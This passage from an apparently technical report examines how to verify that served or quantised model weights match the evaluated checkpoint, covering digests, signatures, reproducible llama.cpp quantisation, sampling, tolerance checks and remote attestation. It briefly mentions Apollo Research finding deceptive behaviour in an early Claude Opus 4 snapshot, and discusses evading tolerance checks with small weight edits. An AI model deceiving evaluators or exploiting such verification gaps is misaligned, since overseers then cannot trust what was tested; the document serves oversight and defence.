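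None of this seriously hinders identifying an evaluated model. Evaluators need to hash the files only once, which takes minutes or at worst hours. Speed matters more to an operator who wants to check the weights every time a server starts, as Gan and Ghodsi recommend. They argue that a single check at download is not enough, citing an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

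### What a signature establishes

A valid signature doesn't show where the bytes came from before someone signed them. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue contains a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer can use the signature to confirm that the download is what NVIDIA published, but would need a digest or signature from Meta to confirm that it matches what Meta released. Liu and Tsai (2026) make the same point in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* about quantised files, which are often made by someone the developer doesn't know.

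NVIDIA signs a model just before publication. By then, evaluators may have finished testing an earlier checkpoint, and the signature would be valid even if the files had changed since. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it advises developers to sign as early as possible and again on release. If developers also signed the checkpoint they gave to evaluators, outsiders could compare its manifest with the released model's and see whether the files had changed.

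The format could also carry evaluation results. The coalition distinguishes claims about a model's digest, its production and its properties, and gives a benchmark score as an example of a property. A signed statement that the model with a given digest reached a given score on a specific test is close to what premise 1 requires. Parties other than the developer can issue such statements, so an outside evaluator could sign its own results. When the signing library reached version 1.0, Google listed tamper-proof evaluation results as planned work.

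A signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false. Under the coalition's approach, users decide whose statements to trust and withdraw that trust if a statement turns out to be wrong. This works reasonably well when errors come to light, but a false claim about which checkpoint produced a test score could go undetected for a long time, because outsiders need the weights to disprove it.

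Signing also covers only stored files. Sharif notes in a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures don't cover a model's outputs.

### Who computes the digest

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can hash them, run the tests on those same files and publish the digest with the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did part of this in 2025, when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service. An evaluator who does this doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about the files. The main risk is that the evaluator makes a mistake, such as hashing one directory and testing another. A script that hashes the files as it loads them largely removes this risk.

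Evaluators who test a closed model through an API don't have its weight files. If the developer supplies a digest, the evaluator can print it in the report but can't verify that the hashed weights produced the replies. The developer might have hashed the wrong checkpoint by accident, or answered the test prompts with a more cautious model than the one it hashed. The evaluator couldn't detect either problem by looking at the digest, because a 256-bit digest looks random whichever weights were hashed.

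Such a digest is only the developer's claim about which weights were tested, but it is more useful than a product name. Once the developer has signed and published the digest, it can't present different files as the tested ones without contradicting itself. An inspector who gains access to the stored weights a year later, perhaps under a court order, can hash them and compare the result with the published digest. Employees who know which checkpoint the evaluators used also have a precise claim to dispute. This works only if the developer publishes the digest before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, the developer could have several checkpoints tested and publish the digest of the one that did best.

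An evaluator could also run the hashing program at the developer's site, but would then have to trust that the developer's machine gives the program the same files it uses to answer the test prompts. Inspecting the machine and its software makes deception harder, and special hardware can further reduce the evaluator's dependence on the operator, but both require far more access than an API account provides.

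### What developers disclose about the tested version

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, some of which are fairly open about the use of several checkpoints. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 names two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the 5 December release. External testers and the teams that measured dangerous capabilities used the near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on the release. Between the two versions, OpenAI trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and it judged that the earlier results still applied.

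That judgement may well have been right, since the changes were small and the base model stayed the same. But readers have only OpenAI's description of the changes. The dangerous-capability results satisfy premise 1 for the near-final checkpoint, at least by name. The claim that they also hold for the release needs separate support, and an outsider could not repeat and check the further training.

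Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a larger difference between checkpoints. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot and advised against releasing it, internally or externally. Anthropic had seen similar problems in early snapshots and reported that later training had largely fixed them. If Anthropic is right, applying Apollo's finding to the released model would be too pessimistic. The card makes clear that the finding concerns the early snapshot, but the evidence that the released model is better comes from Anthropic.

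These cards identify checkpoints by descriptions such as "early" or "near-final", which aren't enough to determine whether a given file is the tested one. The survey by Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that published anything an outsider could use to check this. Developers that keep their weights closed can still publish a digest, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from 256 bits. A developer might worry that digests would reveal how often it changes a model without announcing it. That would be commercially inconvenient, but everyone else would benefit from the information.

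European rules come closer to requiring a digest. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form has an entry for the authenticity of the model. The form's examples of suitable evidence are a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, and the address of the service if it doesn't. An address is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer can change the model served there at any time. The developer of a closed model can therefore complete the entry without identifying the weights.

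The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to describe the versions they offer and how the risks of those versions differ. A developer who follows this carefully will explain which test results belong to which version. But the chapter does not ask for a digest beside each result, so a regulator who receives the documents still has to rely on the developer's own checkpoint names.

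### The Maverick entry on LMArena

When only a name connects a score to a model, the score may belong to a different version from the one released, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta entered a version on LMArena that was listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In its launch announcement, quoted on a blog by Willison, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and, in the same sentence, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. On the same day, Meta released the weights of a different version under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

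Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta openly labelled its leaderboard entry as experimental, but many users assumed it reflected the public release. They began to doubt this when the released model lacked the leaderboard model's expressive, emoji-filled style. Nobody could compare the two sets of weights, so people judged by the tone of the replies.

In its answer, Meta did not dispute the difference. According to the summary in heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company said that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The article adds that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions.

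In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It released more than 2,000 of the recorded contests for public review, with their prompts, replies and votes, and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard. It also changed its rules to commit to reproducible evaluations.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after serving as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the problem went beyond LMArena. A table of "Llama 4" scores would have combined results from several models, and perhaps no single model could have reached all of them.

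A digest would have exposed the mismatch sooner if LMArena had required the weights of each entry, hashed them and published the digest beside the score. Anyone who downloaded the released Maverick could then have hashed it and seen that the digests differed. Meta could have replied that it had only converted the files to another format, and people would have needed the tensors or their values to check that claim. A digest supplied by Meta would have been less useful, but it would still have required the company to state in a checkable form which files it had entered.

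Such a rule would have excluded companies that keep their weights secret, and LMArena's leaderboard would have lost many of its best-known models. The most LMArena could have asked of those companies is a signed digest and a promise to serve the public from the same files.

### How voting machines are certified

US officials face a similar problem with voting machines. A laboratory tests the software once, thousands of counties then use copies of it, and a changed copy could alter an election result. The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies these systems. Federal law doesn't require states to use certified systems, but many states require some form of federal testing or certification.

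The commission's *Testing and Certification Program Manual* requires a trusted build before a system receives a certificate. A test laboratory accredited by the commission carries out the build in consultation with the manufacturer. The laboratory completely erases a computer and installs the documented compiler and other tools on it. It records digests of this environment and checks that the source code matches the code its staff reviewed. Then it compiles the programs and records digests of the result.

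The finished software goes to a repository that the commission has approved, so the manufacturer doesn't control the only reference copy. The manufacturer also has to supply tools that let election officials confirm that a machine in the field holds the certified software. It has to submit any later system changes to the commission.

The division of labour is the most instructive part for model weights. The laboratory that examines the system also produces the digests, before anyone receives a certificate. Officials who check a machine years later compare it with a reference that neither they nor the manufacturer made. With closed AI models, by contrast, the developer chooses the checkpoint, holds the only copy, reports which version the evaluators saw and runs the servers.

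A field comparison that runs on the voting machine itself has the same weakness as a microcontroller's verify command. Tools from the manufacturer could also contain errors. Careful officials therefore read the storage from another device where they can, and keep the machines under seal between elections.

AI developers could easily copy some of this practice. A developer could deposit a signed manifest of the evaluated checkpoint with a regulator or another third party, at almost no cost and without sharing the weights. Having a laboratory produce the files is much harder. An ordinary computer can compile a voting program quickly, but training a large model takes months on thousands of processors, and few laboratories could repeat it. A laboratory could more realistically take over at the final checkpoint, when only conversion and quantisation remain. It would hash the checkpoint, carry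 out those steps itself and record the digests of the files that go to the servers. The developer would have to let the laboratory handle its weights, much as voting-machine manufacturers hand over their source code.

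## Reproducing a quantised file from the evaluated weights

A laboratory that quantises the evaluated checkpoint knows where the served file came from. Anyone else sees two sets of files with different bytes and unrelated digests. Unless they can obtain the evaluated weights, they have to take the publisher's word that one set derives from the other. If they can, they can repeat the conversion from its recorded inputs and compare the result with the served file. This re-derivation resembles the rebuilds that Debian runs on compiled programs.

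A checker can reproduce a quantised file only if they have every input and the same inputs always give the same bytes. Publishers of the most popular quantised models rarely record all the inputs, and the usual software can give different bytes on different machines. Both problems look easy to fix for new files, but they are harder to fix for older ones.

### The inputs of a quantised file

Most of the evidence comes from llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and its file format, GGUF. A publisher usually makes a GGUF file in two steps. A converter rewrites the developer's checkpoint as a 16-bit GGUF file, and a program called llama-quantize then rounds the weights to fewer bits. Liu and Tsai treat the second step as a function with five inputs:

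- W, the weights, normally the 16-bit GGUF file
- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor and any other options
- C, the calibration data, which show how much each weight matters
- M, the non-weight parts, such as the tokenizer and the template that formats prompts
- E, the build environment, meaning the llama.cpp release, the compiler, its settings and the processor type

The quantised file is then Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the quantising program.

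Publishers usually describe the recipe with a short label that leaves out many details, such as Q4_K_M, a preset that stores most tensors at about four bits and some at more. Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page lists options for setting the format of individual tensors, treating the first and last tensors differently, removing layers and overwriting header metadata. According to the newsletter The Kaitchup, some tools now choose a format for each layer to reach a given average size. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a repository of compressed copies of a very large Chinese model, describes one such mixture, which stores most of the model at under two bits per weight, some parts at about four or five, and one small but sensitive part at 32.

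Calibration data help the program put rounding errors where they do least harm. An error in a weight matters more if the model usually multiplies that weight by a large number. The publisher therefore runs the model over sample text and records statistics for its weights in a file called an importance matrix. The Qwen developers suggest this step in their documentation for users who find the quantisation errors too large.

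### How a small change in the scale changes a code

Suppose a block holds the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.0497, again with codes from −7 to 7. The largest magnitude gives a scale of 0.100. The table compares the codes for that scale with those for a slightly smaller one:

| Weight | Divided by 0.100 | Code | Divided by 0.099 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.200 | 1 | 1.212 | 1 |
| −0.70 | −7.000 | −7 | −7.071 | −7 |
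| 0.33 | 3.300 | 3 | 3.333 | 3 |
| 0.0497 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.502 | 1 |

A scale of 0.099 is only 1% smaller, but it changes the last weight's code from 0 to 1, so the server uses 0.099 instead of 0.

The simplest llama.cpp formats calculate the scale directly from the largest weight. A comment in *ggml quants*, a copy of the relevant source code, describes one of these routines as a "reference implementation for deterministic creation of model files". For newer formats, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the lowest total error. To calculate that total, it restores the weights from their codes, squares the errors, multiplies each square by the importance of its weight and adds up the results.

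If all four weights are equally important, the total is 0.00377 for a scale of 0.100 and 0.00401 for 0.099, so the program keeps 0.100. If the calibration data make the last weight eight times as important as the others, the totals are 0.02106 and 0.02102, so the program chooses 0.099. At seven times, the totals are 0.018591 and 0.018592, and the program chooses 0.100 again, by about one part in ten thousand. The arithmetic in llama.cpp is precise enough to get this case right, but a large model has many millions of blocks, and in some of them the candidates are so close that the last digit of an intermediate result determines which scale the program chooses.

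### Why two sound computers disagree

That last digit can depend on the compiler. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Many processors also have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which does both operations and rounds only once, at the end, giving 0.0088. Both computers are working correctly, although only the fused result is exact here.

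Programmers usually let the compiler decide whether to fuse a multiplication and an addition, a step called contraction. Inria's *FP_CONTRACT OFF* says that gcc ignored the C language's standard instruction against fusing, and suggests the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` as an alternative. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, from the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, reports that Apple's compiler began fusing by default in version 14. Programmers working on a 3GPP codec then found that its output was no longer bit-identical after they reorganised the code. They considered the same setting as a fix.

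Liu and Tsai tested whether llama.cpp release b10448 produces the same quantised file on different machines. They compiled it on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. On both, they quantised the same 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B into four formats without calibration data. Ten runs of the same program on the same machine gave identical bytes, but the files from the two machines differed in three of the four formats. The exception was Q8_0, an 8-bit format that involves no search for a scale.

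The Arm compiler had fused the operations, but the x86 compiler hadn't, because llama.cpp compiles this code to run on even the oldest 64-bit x86 processors, which lack the fused instruction. When Liu and Tsai switched contraction off, all four formats matched across the two machines. A contributor to llama.cpp had already reported the cause and proposed the setting, so their result independently confirmed that report.

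Debian's rebuilders can often remove a mismatch by fixing a date or leaving out a directory name, but that would not work here because all the differences were in the weights. In the 4-bit Q4_K_M file, about 0.22% of the weights changed, half of them by less than 1.4% of their tensor's standard deviation. The share of differing bytes was larger in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

Switching contraction off hardly affects quality. Liu and Tsai found that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. They tested only one small model, one format and one collection of text, so larger models should be tested separately, but the cause gives no reason to expect unfused arithmetic to do worse in general.

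It isn't clear whether llama.cpp has adopted the setting. The proposal was still open in September 2026. The changelog of llama-cpp-ex, which lets Elixir programs use llama.cpp, covers later releases up to b11957 in detail and has no entry for the setting, but it leaves out some changes, so the setting may have been adopted anyway. Until a publisher confirms the setting, a checker should assume that files made on Arm machines depend on the compiler.

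### What publishers record

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, the Q4_K_M version if there was one, and read its header and the repository's model card, the page that describes the model. They checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the software release and the build environment. None of the 198 repositories met all of these conditions.

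No GGUF file recorded the environment, largely because the format has no field for it. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release, 18 of them because two publishers include it in their standard template. No card listed the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting. Sixty cards mentioned particular hardware, but only as advice on running the model.

The other inputs were easier to find. For 148 of the 198 repositories, an outsider could obtain both the weights and the calibration data, so only the environment and version record was missing. This count is generous because a fine-tuned model qualifies if its parent model's weights are public. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain the full-precision file.

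The result of 0 out of 198 therefore reflects how little publishers record, and doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. A checker can guess the environment, and if the digests match, the guess was good enough. Liu and Tsai tried this with four of the 198 files and matched three. They did not measure the rate for the rest. They expect the environment to matter for the 154 files that use a scale search, but leave open whether it matters for the formats of the other 44.

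If the checker guesses the environment used to quantise the file, a match is convincing, but after a mismatch the checker can't tell whether the guess was wrong or someone altered the file. A mismatch is informative only if the environment was recorded.

### Trial rebuilds

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from the publisher bartowski, which were 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models. Bartowski discloses the llama.cpp release, the importance matrix and the full-precision GGUF file, which is more than most publishers disclose. For each tensor, Liu and Tsai compared the digest of the rebuilt data with that of the published data. They left out the header because llama-quantize writes into it the importance matrix's path on the publisher's disk.

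The table gives the number of tensors that matched. "Card only" means the disclosed inputs and the standard preset.

| File | Tensors | Card only, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, Arm | With recipe and contraction off, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M (each) | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 (each) | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
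| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

Working from the model cards alone, Liu and Tsai completely matched only one of the eight files. The main obstacle was the recipe, meaning the format of each tensor. The cards for the Qwen3.5 models list the format as "Q4_K_M" or "Q8_0", but the publisher had kept some tensors at 32 bits and changed the format of others. The header of the published file lists every tensor's format, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from it. Other people copy recipes for convenience; for example, *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates*, by spicyneuron, presents a tool that uses existing files as templates for new ones. Copying the recipe doesn't make the check circular, because it fixes only each tensor's format, not the numbers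 in it.

With the recipe, seven of the eight files matched on x86. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 quantised versions of the smallest model, and every one matched with the recipe, while none matched when rebuilt from only the name of its format. For a 4-bit copy of Granite 4.2 3B, an IBM model with a different design, the recipe increased the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

On Arm, five of the eight files matched once contraction was off. Two more differed in only one tensor each. Those tensors contain blocks in which every weight is 0, so the scale is also 0 and the program divides 0 by 0. The two processors convert the undefined result to different codes, but any code multiplied by a scale of 0 gives 0. The rebuilt weights are numerically equal but not bit-exact. A checker could accept such a pair by making an exact comparison of values instead of bytes.

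Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the last file, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, with any of the six combinations of machine, compiler and setting they tried. At best, half the tensors matched. The publisher had made the file with an older llama.cpp release, b3772, which compiles the quantising code for the exact processor of the machine that builds it. In a pilot with another model from the same release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file.

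Compiling a program for one processor also makes the program itself harder to reproduce. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) proposed turning this off for reproducible builds, because different machines had been producing different binaries. The llama.cpp project accepted the change in January 2025. Files made before such changes may be impossible to reproduce unless the publisher knows which computer made them.

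These rebuilds start from the 16-bit GGUF file, but evaluators are more likely to have tested the developer's original checkpoint. Premise 2 therefore also depends on reproducing the conversion from that checkpoint to the GGUF file. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and got exactly the published 16-bit file. A newer release of the converter produced the same tensors with different notes in the header. This one success is encouraging, and the conversion involves little arithmetic whose result could vary, but other models may need other converters.

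### Calibration data that could not be recomputed

For the rebuilds, Liu and Tsai used the publisher's own importance matrix. They also tried to reproduce the one for the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the same text and the stated release. The amount of text behind each of the 186 entries matched, but none of the entries had importance values that matched exactly. The values were typically off by about 5 parts in 100,000. The Arm and x86 machines also produced different values from each other, and switching contraction off on the Arm machine made no difference.

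The order of additions is a likely cause, because each importance value is a sum over a long text. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, however often the computer repeats it. If the computer first adds two of the small numbers, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Processors group long sums in different ways to save time, and Liu and Tsai didn't find out how the publisher's machine had grouped these.

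Errors this small still change the quantised file. When Liu and Tsai used their own matrix in place of the published one, 141 of the 335 tensors differed. A checker therefore needs the matrix itself. *Kimi K3 GGUF* discloses far more than usual, including the build commands, the quantisation settings and the mix of calibration texts, but on this evidence a description of the texts would not be enough to reproduce a file.

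Publishing the matrix makes the conversion repeatable but does not show that the matrix is a good one. Someone could choose the sample text, or edit the values, so that particular weights round badly, and the rebuilt file would still match.

### What a signature leaves out and a manifest adds

A signature on a quantised file shows who published it, but doesn't show that it was made from the evaluated weights. A publisher could alter some weights after quantising and still sign the result validly. The developer's signature on the original files can't verify the quantised file either, because the quantised file has a different digest.

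Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises the model should sign a manifest of the inputs, which attaches the signature to a claim that others can test. Their trials show how specific the manifest's entries have to be.

| Entry | What it should contain | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Digests of the evaluated checkpoint and of the 16-bit file made from it, with the converter's release | The publisher's 16-bit file is already one step away from what evaluators tested |
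| Recipe | The format of every tensor and all other options | The label Q4_K_M did not reproduce any of the four 4-bit Qwen files |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, or its digest and a place to download it | A recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors |
| Non-weight parts | Digests of the tokenizer, prompt template and settings | Someone could change the model's replies without touching a weight |
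| Build environment | Software release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Default builds on Arm and x86 disagreed |
| Result | Digest of the quantised file, or of each tensor | Checkers need to know which file the claim is about |

The first entry must match the digest in the evaluation report. If the evaluators tested an earlier checkpoint, successful rebuilds don't make their results any more relevant to the served model.

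In Liu and Tsai's scheme, a few independent rebuilders reproduce the file and publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Most users consult the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves. Rebuilding is modest work because quantising needs no training. Liu and Tsai ran their experiments, on models of up to 14 billion weights, on one Apple computer and one workstation. Anyone with similar equipment can rebuild the file for a public model, but only the developer, or a laboratory it trusts with the weights, can do so for a closed one.

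Existing standards don't require enough information to reproduce a quantised file. Sharif's draft standard records digests of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising program. The program's 256-bit digest identifies it, but someone with a different processor can't use the digest to recreate an equivalent program. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration data or a usable description of the environment. A tool called ggufpacker already records these inputs and repeats the conversion on several machines.

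The chain is shorter when the developer quantises its own model. IBM converts its Granite models to GGUF with public scripts, and for Granite 4.2 it names the llama.cpp release, b9850. Because IBM is responsible for both the original weights and the quantised file, it could add the missing entries itself.

### Checking a random sample of blocks

A checker might hope to save work by rebuilding only some blocks, chosen at random. Suppose the file has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and the checker rebuilds k. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k blocks from N. Of these, C(N − m, k) avoid every altered block. If all choices are equally likely, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

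P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

If two of ten blocks have been altered and a checker rebuilds three chosen at random, the probability of missing both altered blocks is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. The checker therefore has about a 53% chance of catching the change.

For large files, the probability of missing all m altered blocks is approximately (1 − k/N)^m, because each one is missed with probability 1 − k/N. If ten blocks in a million are altered, a 95% chance of detection requires (1 − k/N)^10 = 0.05, so k/N is about 0.259. The checker has to rebuild about 259,000 blocks, more than a quarter of the file. About 3,000 checks are enough if a thousand blocks are altered, but 950,000 are needed if only one is.

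Sampling is good at finding accidents such as the wrong checkpoint, which changes nearly every block. It is likely to miss a careful edit, and published attacks have changed a model's behaviour by altering only a few weights.

Sampling blocks also saves less than it seems to, because the checker needs proof that the original weights in each sampled block belong to the evaluated model. If the developer published only one digest for the whole file, the checker has to download the whole file to verify any block, which is about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Liu and Tsai conclude that a checker who can repeat the conversion should repeat all of it.

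### Why a tolerance is weaker than an exact match

If machines that haven't been tampered with produce different values for 0.22% of the weights, a checker could accept any file that is close enough to the rebuilt one. Sharif's draft allows for this by setting an error tolerance for each layer. A tolerance will catch large mistakes, and it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the right checkpoint went into the quantiser.

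A check with a tolerance offers much less protection against someone who means to deceive. The tolerance has to be wide enough for every honest environment, and in Liu and Tsai's comparisons the honest differences varied about tenfold from one pair of environments to another. Anyone who knows the limit can stay below it. Liu and Tsai found that deliberate edits small enough to fall within the honest variation can still change a model's answers. Better statistics might leave less room for such edits, but Liu and Tsai present theirs as a description of the problem, not as a defence.

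If the recorded inputs allow only one legitimate result, an exact match leaves no such room, because changing a single bit changes the digest. A checker can also require an exact match with any one of a short list of results, one for each environment the publisher might have used. This is still an equality test, but it depends on the list being complete, and the pilot with release b3772 shows how easily a legitimate file can be missing from it.

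### Methods that quantise on GPUs

Companies that serve models on GPUs often use other quantisation methods, and there is little evidence on whether their output can be reproduced bit for bit. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to compensate for the error. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them before rounding, so that they lose less precision. Both methods depend on calibration data and usually run on a GPU.

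Liu and Tsai tested neither method and warn that each may have more than one honest result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the number of prompts processed together can noticeably change a model's replies, because small early rounding differences grow into different chains of reasoning. That paper doesn't study how quantised files are made, but calibration also runs the model on a GPU, so its statistics could shift for the same reasons. With GPTQ, one code that rounds the other way would also change the adjustments to the weights after it. A checker also couldn't rebuild a block in isolation, because its codes depend on the rounding that came before.

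Someone could settle much of this by running GPTQ on two different GPUs and comparing the files. AWQ may be easier to reproduce, because its calibration yields scaling factors that a publisher could release, just like an importance matrix. According to the Qwen documentation, users can bring AWQ scales to llama.cpp, so the final rounding could be done on a CPU, where the result is easier to repeat.

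Another popular library, bitsandbytes, usually quantises the weights as it loads them. The server's disk then holds only the full-precision file, whose digest may match that of the evaluated file even though the server computes with different, quantised weights. The record for such a server has to include the library's version and settings.

### Testing the quantised file instead

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the file that users will get. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), which tests how well small models handle failing servers, lists the repository, version and download date of each GGUF file it used. Those files are labelled 16-bit, but the practice works equally well for 4-bit files. Each version identifier has seven hexadecimal characters, or 28 bits, which is plenty to avoid confusion but not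 enough to rule out a deliberate substitute, so a full digest would be better.

If the evaluated file is already quantised, matching digests are enough to establish premise 2. The evaluation results also reflect any effect of rounding on the model's behaviour, which re-derivation can't measure. Evaluating the quantised file is the better first choice for a developer that serves a model in one or two formats, and it requires no change to the quantising software.

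The work of testing grows with the number of formats. The smallest model in the trials had 23 quantised versions, and no evaluator will spend weeks on each. Testing also covers only some prompts, so it could miss a hidden behaviour that someone added while quantising the model. A matching rebuild rules out such an addition, whichever prompt would trigger it. It doesn't rule out harm already present in the original weights, including weights that someone prepared so that the harm appears only after honest rounding. A regulator worried about a dishonest publisher would therefore want both the tests and a rebuild.

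Some conversions can't be repeated exactly, and some developers won't let a rebuilder see the weights. In those cases the developer could run the conversion on hardware that signs a statement identifying the program, its inputs and the file it produced. Liu and Tsai regard this as a fallback and haven't tried it. The conversion would no longer need to be repeatable, but the checker would have to trust the hardware and examine the program.

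## Checking the weights on the machine that serves them

According to premise 3, the serving machines use the identified file to produce the replies. A hosting company can't establish this just by checking the digest when it downloads the weights, because its servers may load a different directory or an administrator may replace the file later. An engineer can read back the memory of a microcontroller on the bench, but a customer can't do that with a server in someone else's data centre. If the customer asks for the digest of the weights in use, the operator's own software computes the answer, so a dishonest operator can send the expected digest whatever the server has loaded. Replaced firmware in a read-protected chip can give a false answer in much the same way.

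With remote attestation, the customer no longer depends on the operator's answer. The server's processor signs a statement about the software the machine started with, using a key the operator doesn't have.

### How remote attestation works

The processor can certify only software that it keeps separate from the rest of the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the main operating system and the computer's administrators. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD can isolate a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), so ordinary programs run inside it unchanged.

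Most large models run on GPUs, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that protecting only the CPU isn't enough, because weights and prompts also pass through GPU memory. Recent NVIDIA GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, which encrypts their link to the CPU and lets them produce their own signed report.

Attestation begins with measurements taken as the machine starts. Before running each component, such as the firmware or the kernel (the core of the operating system), the machine hashes it and adds the digest to a register. The register's new value is the hash of its old value joined to the component's digest. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.

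The customer's software, or client, then sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The processor puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the client: that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. The last check prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

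The reference value is the hardest of these to obtain. If the server's software is open and has a reproducible build, which Debian now requires of its packages, anyone can compile it and calculate the measurement that a genuine server should report. Cohere, which develops language models and hosts them for businesses, publishes approved values in signed releases. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, outsiders can confirm these values by rebuilding the software from source.

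A correct report doesn't by itself show which machine is answering. Suppose an operator runs the approved model on one TEE and a cheaper model on ordinary servers. An ordinary server could pass the client's nonce to the TEE, return the genuine report and then answer the prompts itself. To prevent this, the TEE creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the signed report. The client encrypts its prompt with that key. The ordinary server can relay the encrypted prompt but can't read it, because the private key never leaves the TEE.

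### The gap between launch and loading

The measurement covers what the machine started with, but a server usually loads the weights from disk after it has started. The report could therefore be correct without covering the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models inside TEEs, describes its solution, a program called Modelwrap, which puts a short value that identifies the weights into the server's start-up settings, along with a mechanism that blocks the server from reading any other weights. The measurement covers both, so the report commits the server to particular weights before it loads them.

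The short value comes from a Merkle tree, a way of arranging hashes so that a program can check one piece of a large file without reading the rest. Modelwrap splits the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill another 4-kilobyte block. Modelwrap then hashes these new blocks and repeats the process until only one block is left. For 140 gigabytes of weights, the numbers are as follows.

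| Contents | Blocks of 4 kilobytes |
|---|---|
| The weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 267,029 |
| Hashes of those 267,029 blocks | 2,087 |
| Hashes of those 2,087 blocks | 17 |
| Hashes of those 17 blocks | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the root hash, and its 32 bytes depend on every bit of the weights. Changing one weight changes the hash of its block, then one block at each of the four levels above, and finally the root. The four levels of hashes take up 1.1 gigabytes, about 0.8% of the size of the weights, the same share that Tinfoil measured.

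A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity enforces the match. When the inference server reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root hash in the start-up settings. The server gets the data if every hash matches and a read error otherwise. The server program needs no changes, and the method is well tested because Android phones have used it to protect their system files since 2013.

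A Merkle tree would also let a checker who has the root hash check a random sample of a quantised file without the whole original file. The checker would need only the sampled blocks of the original weights and the hashes on their paths to the root.

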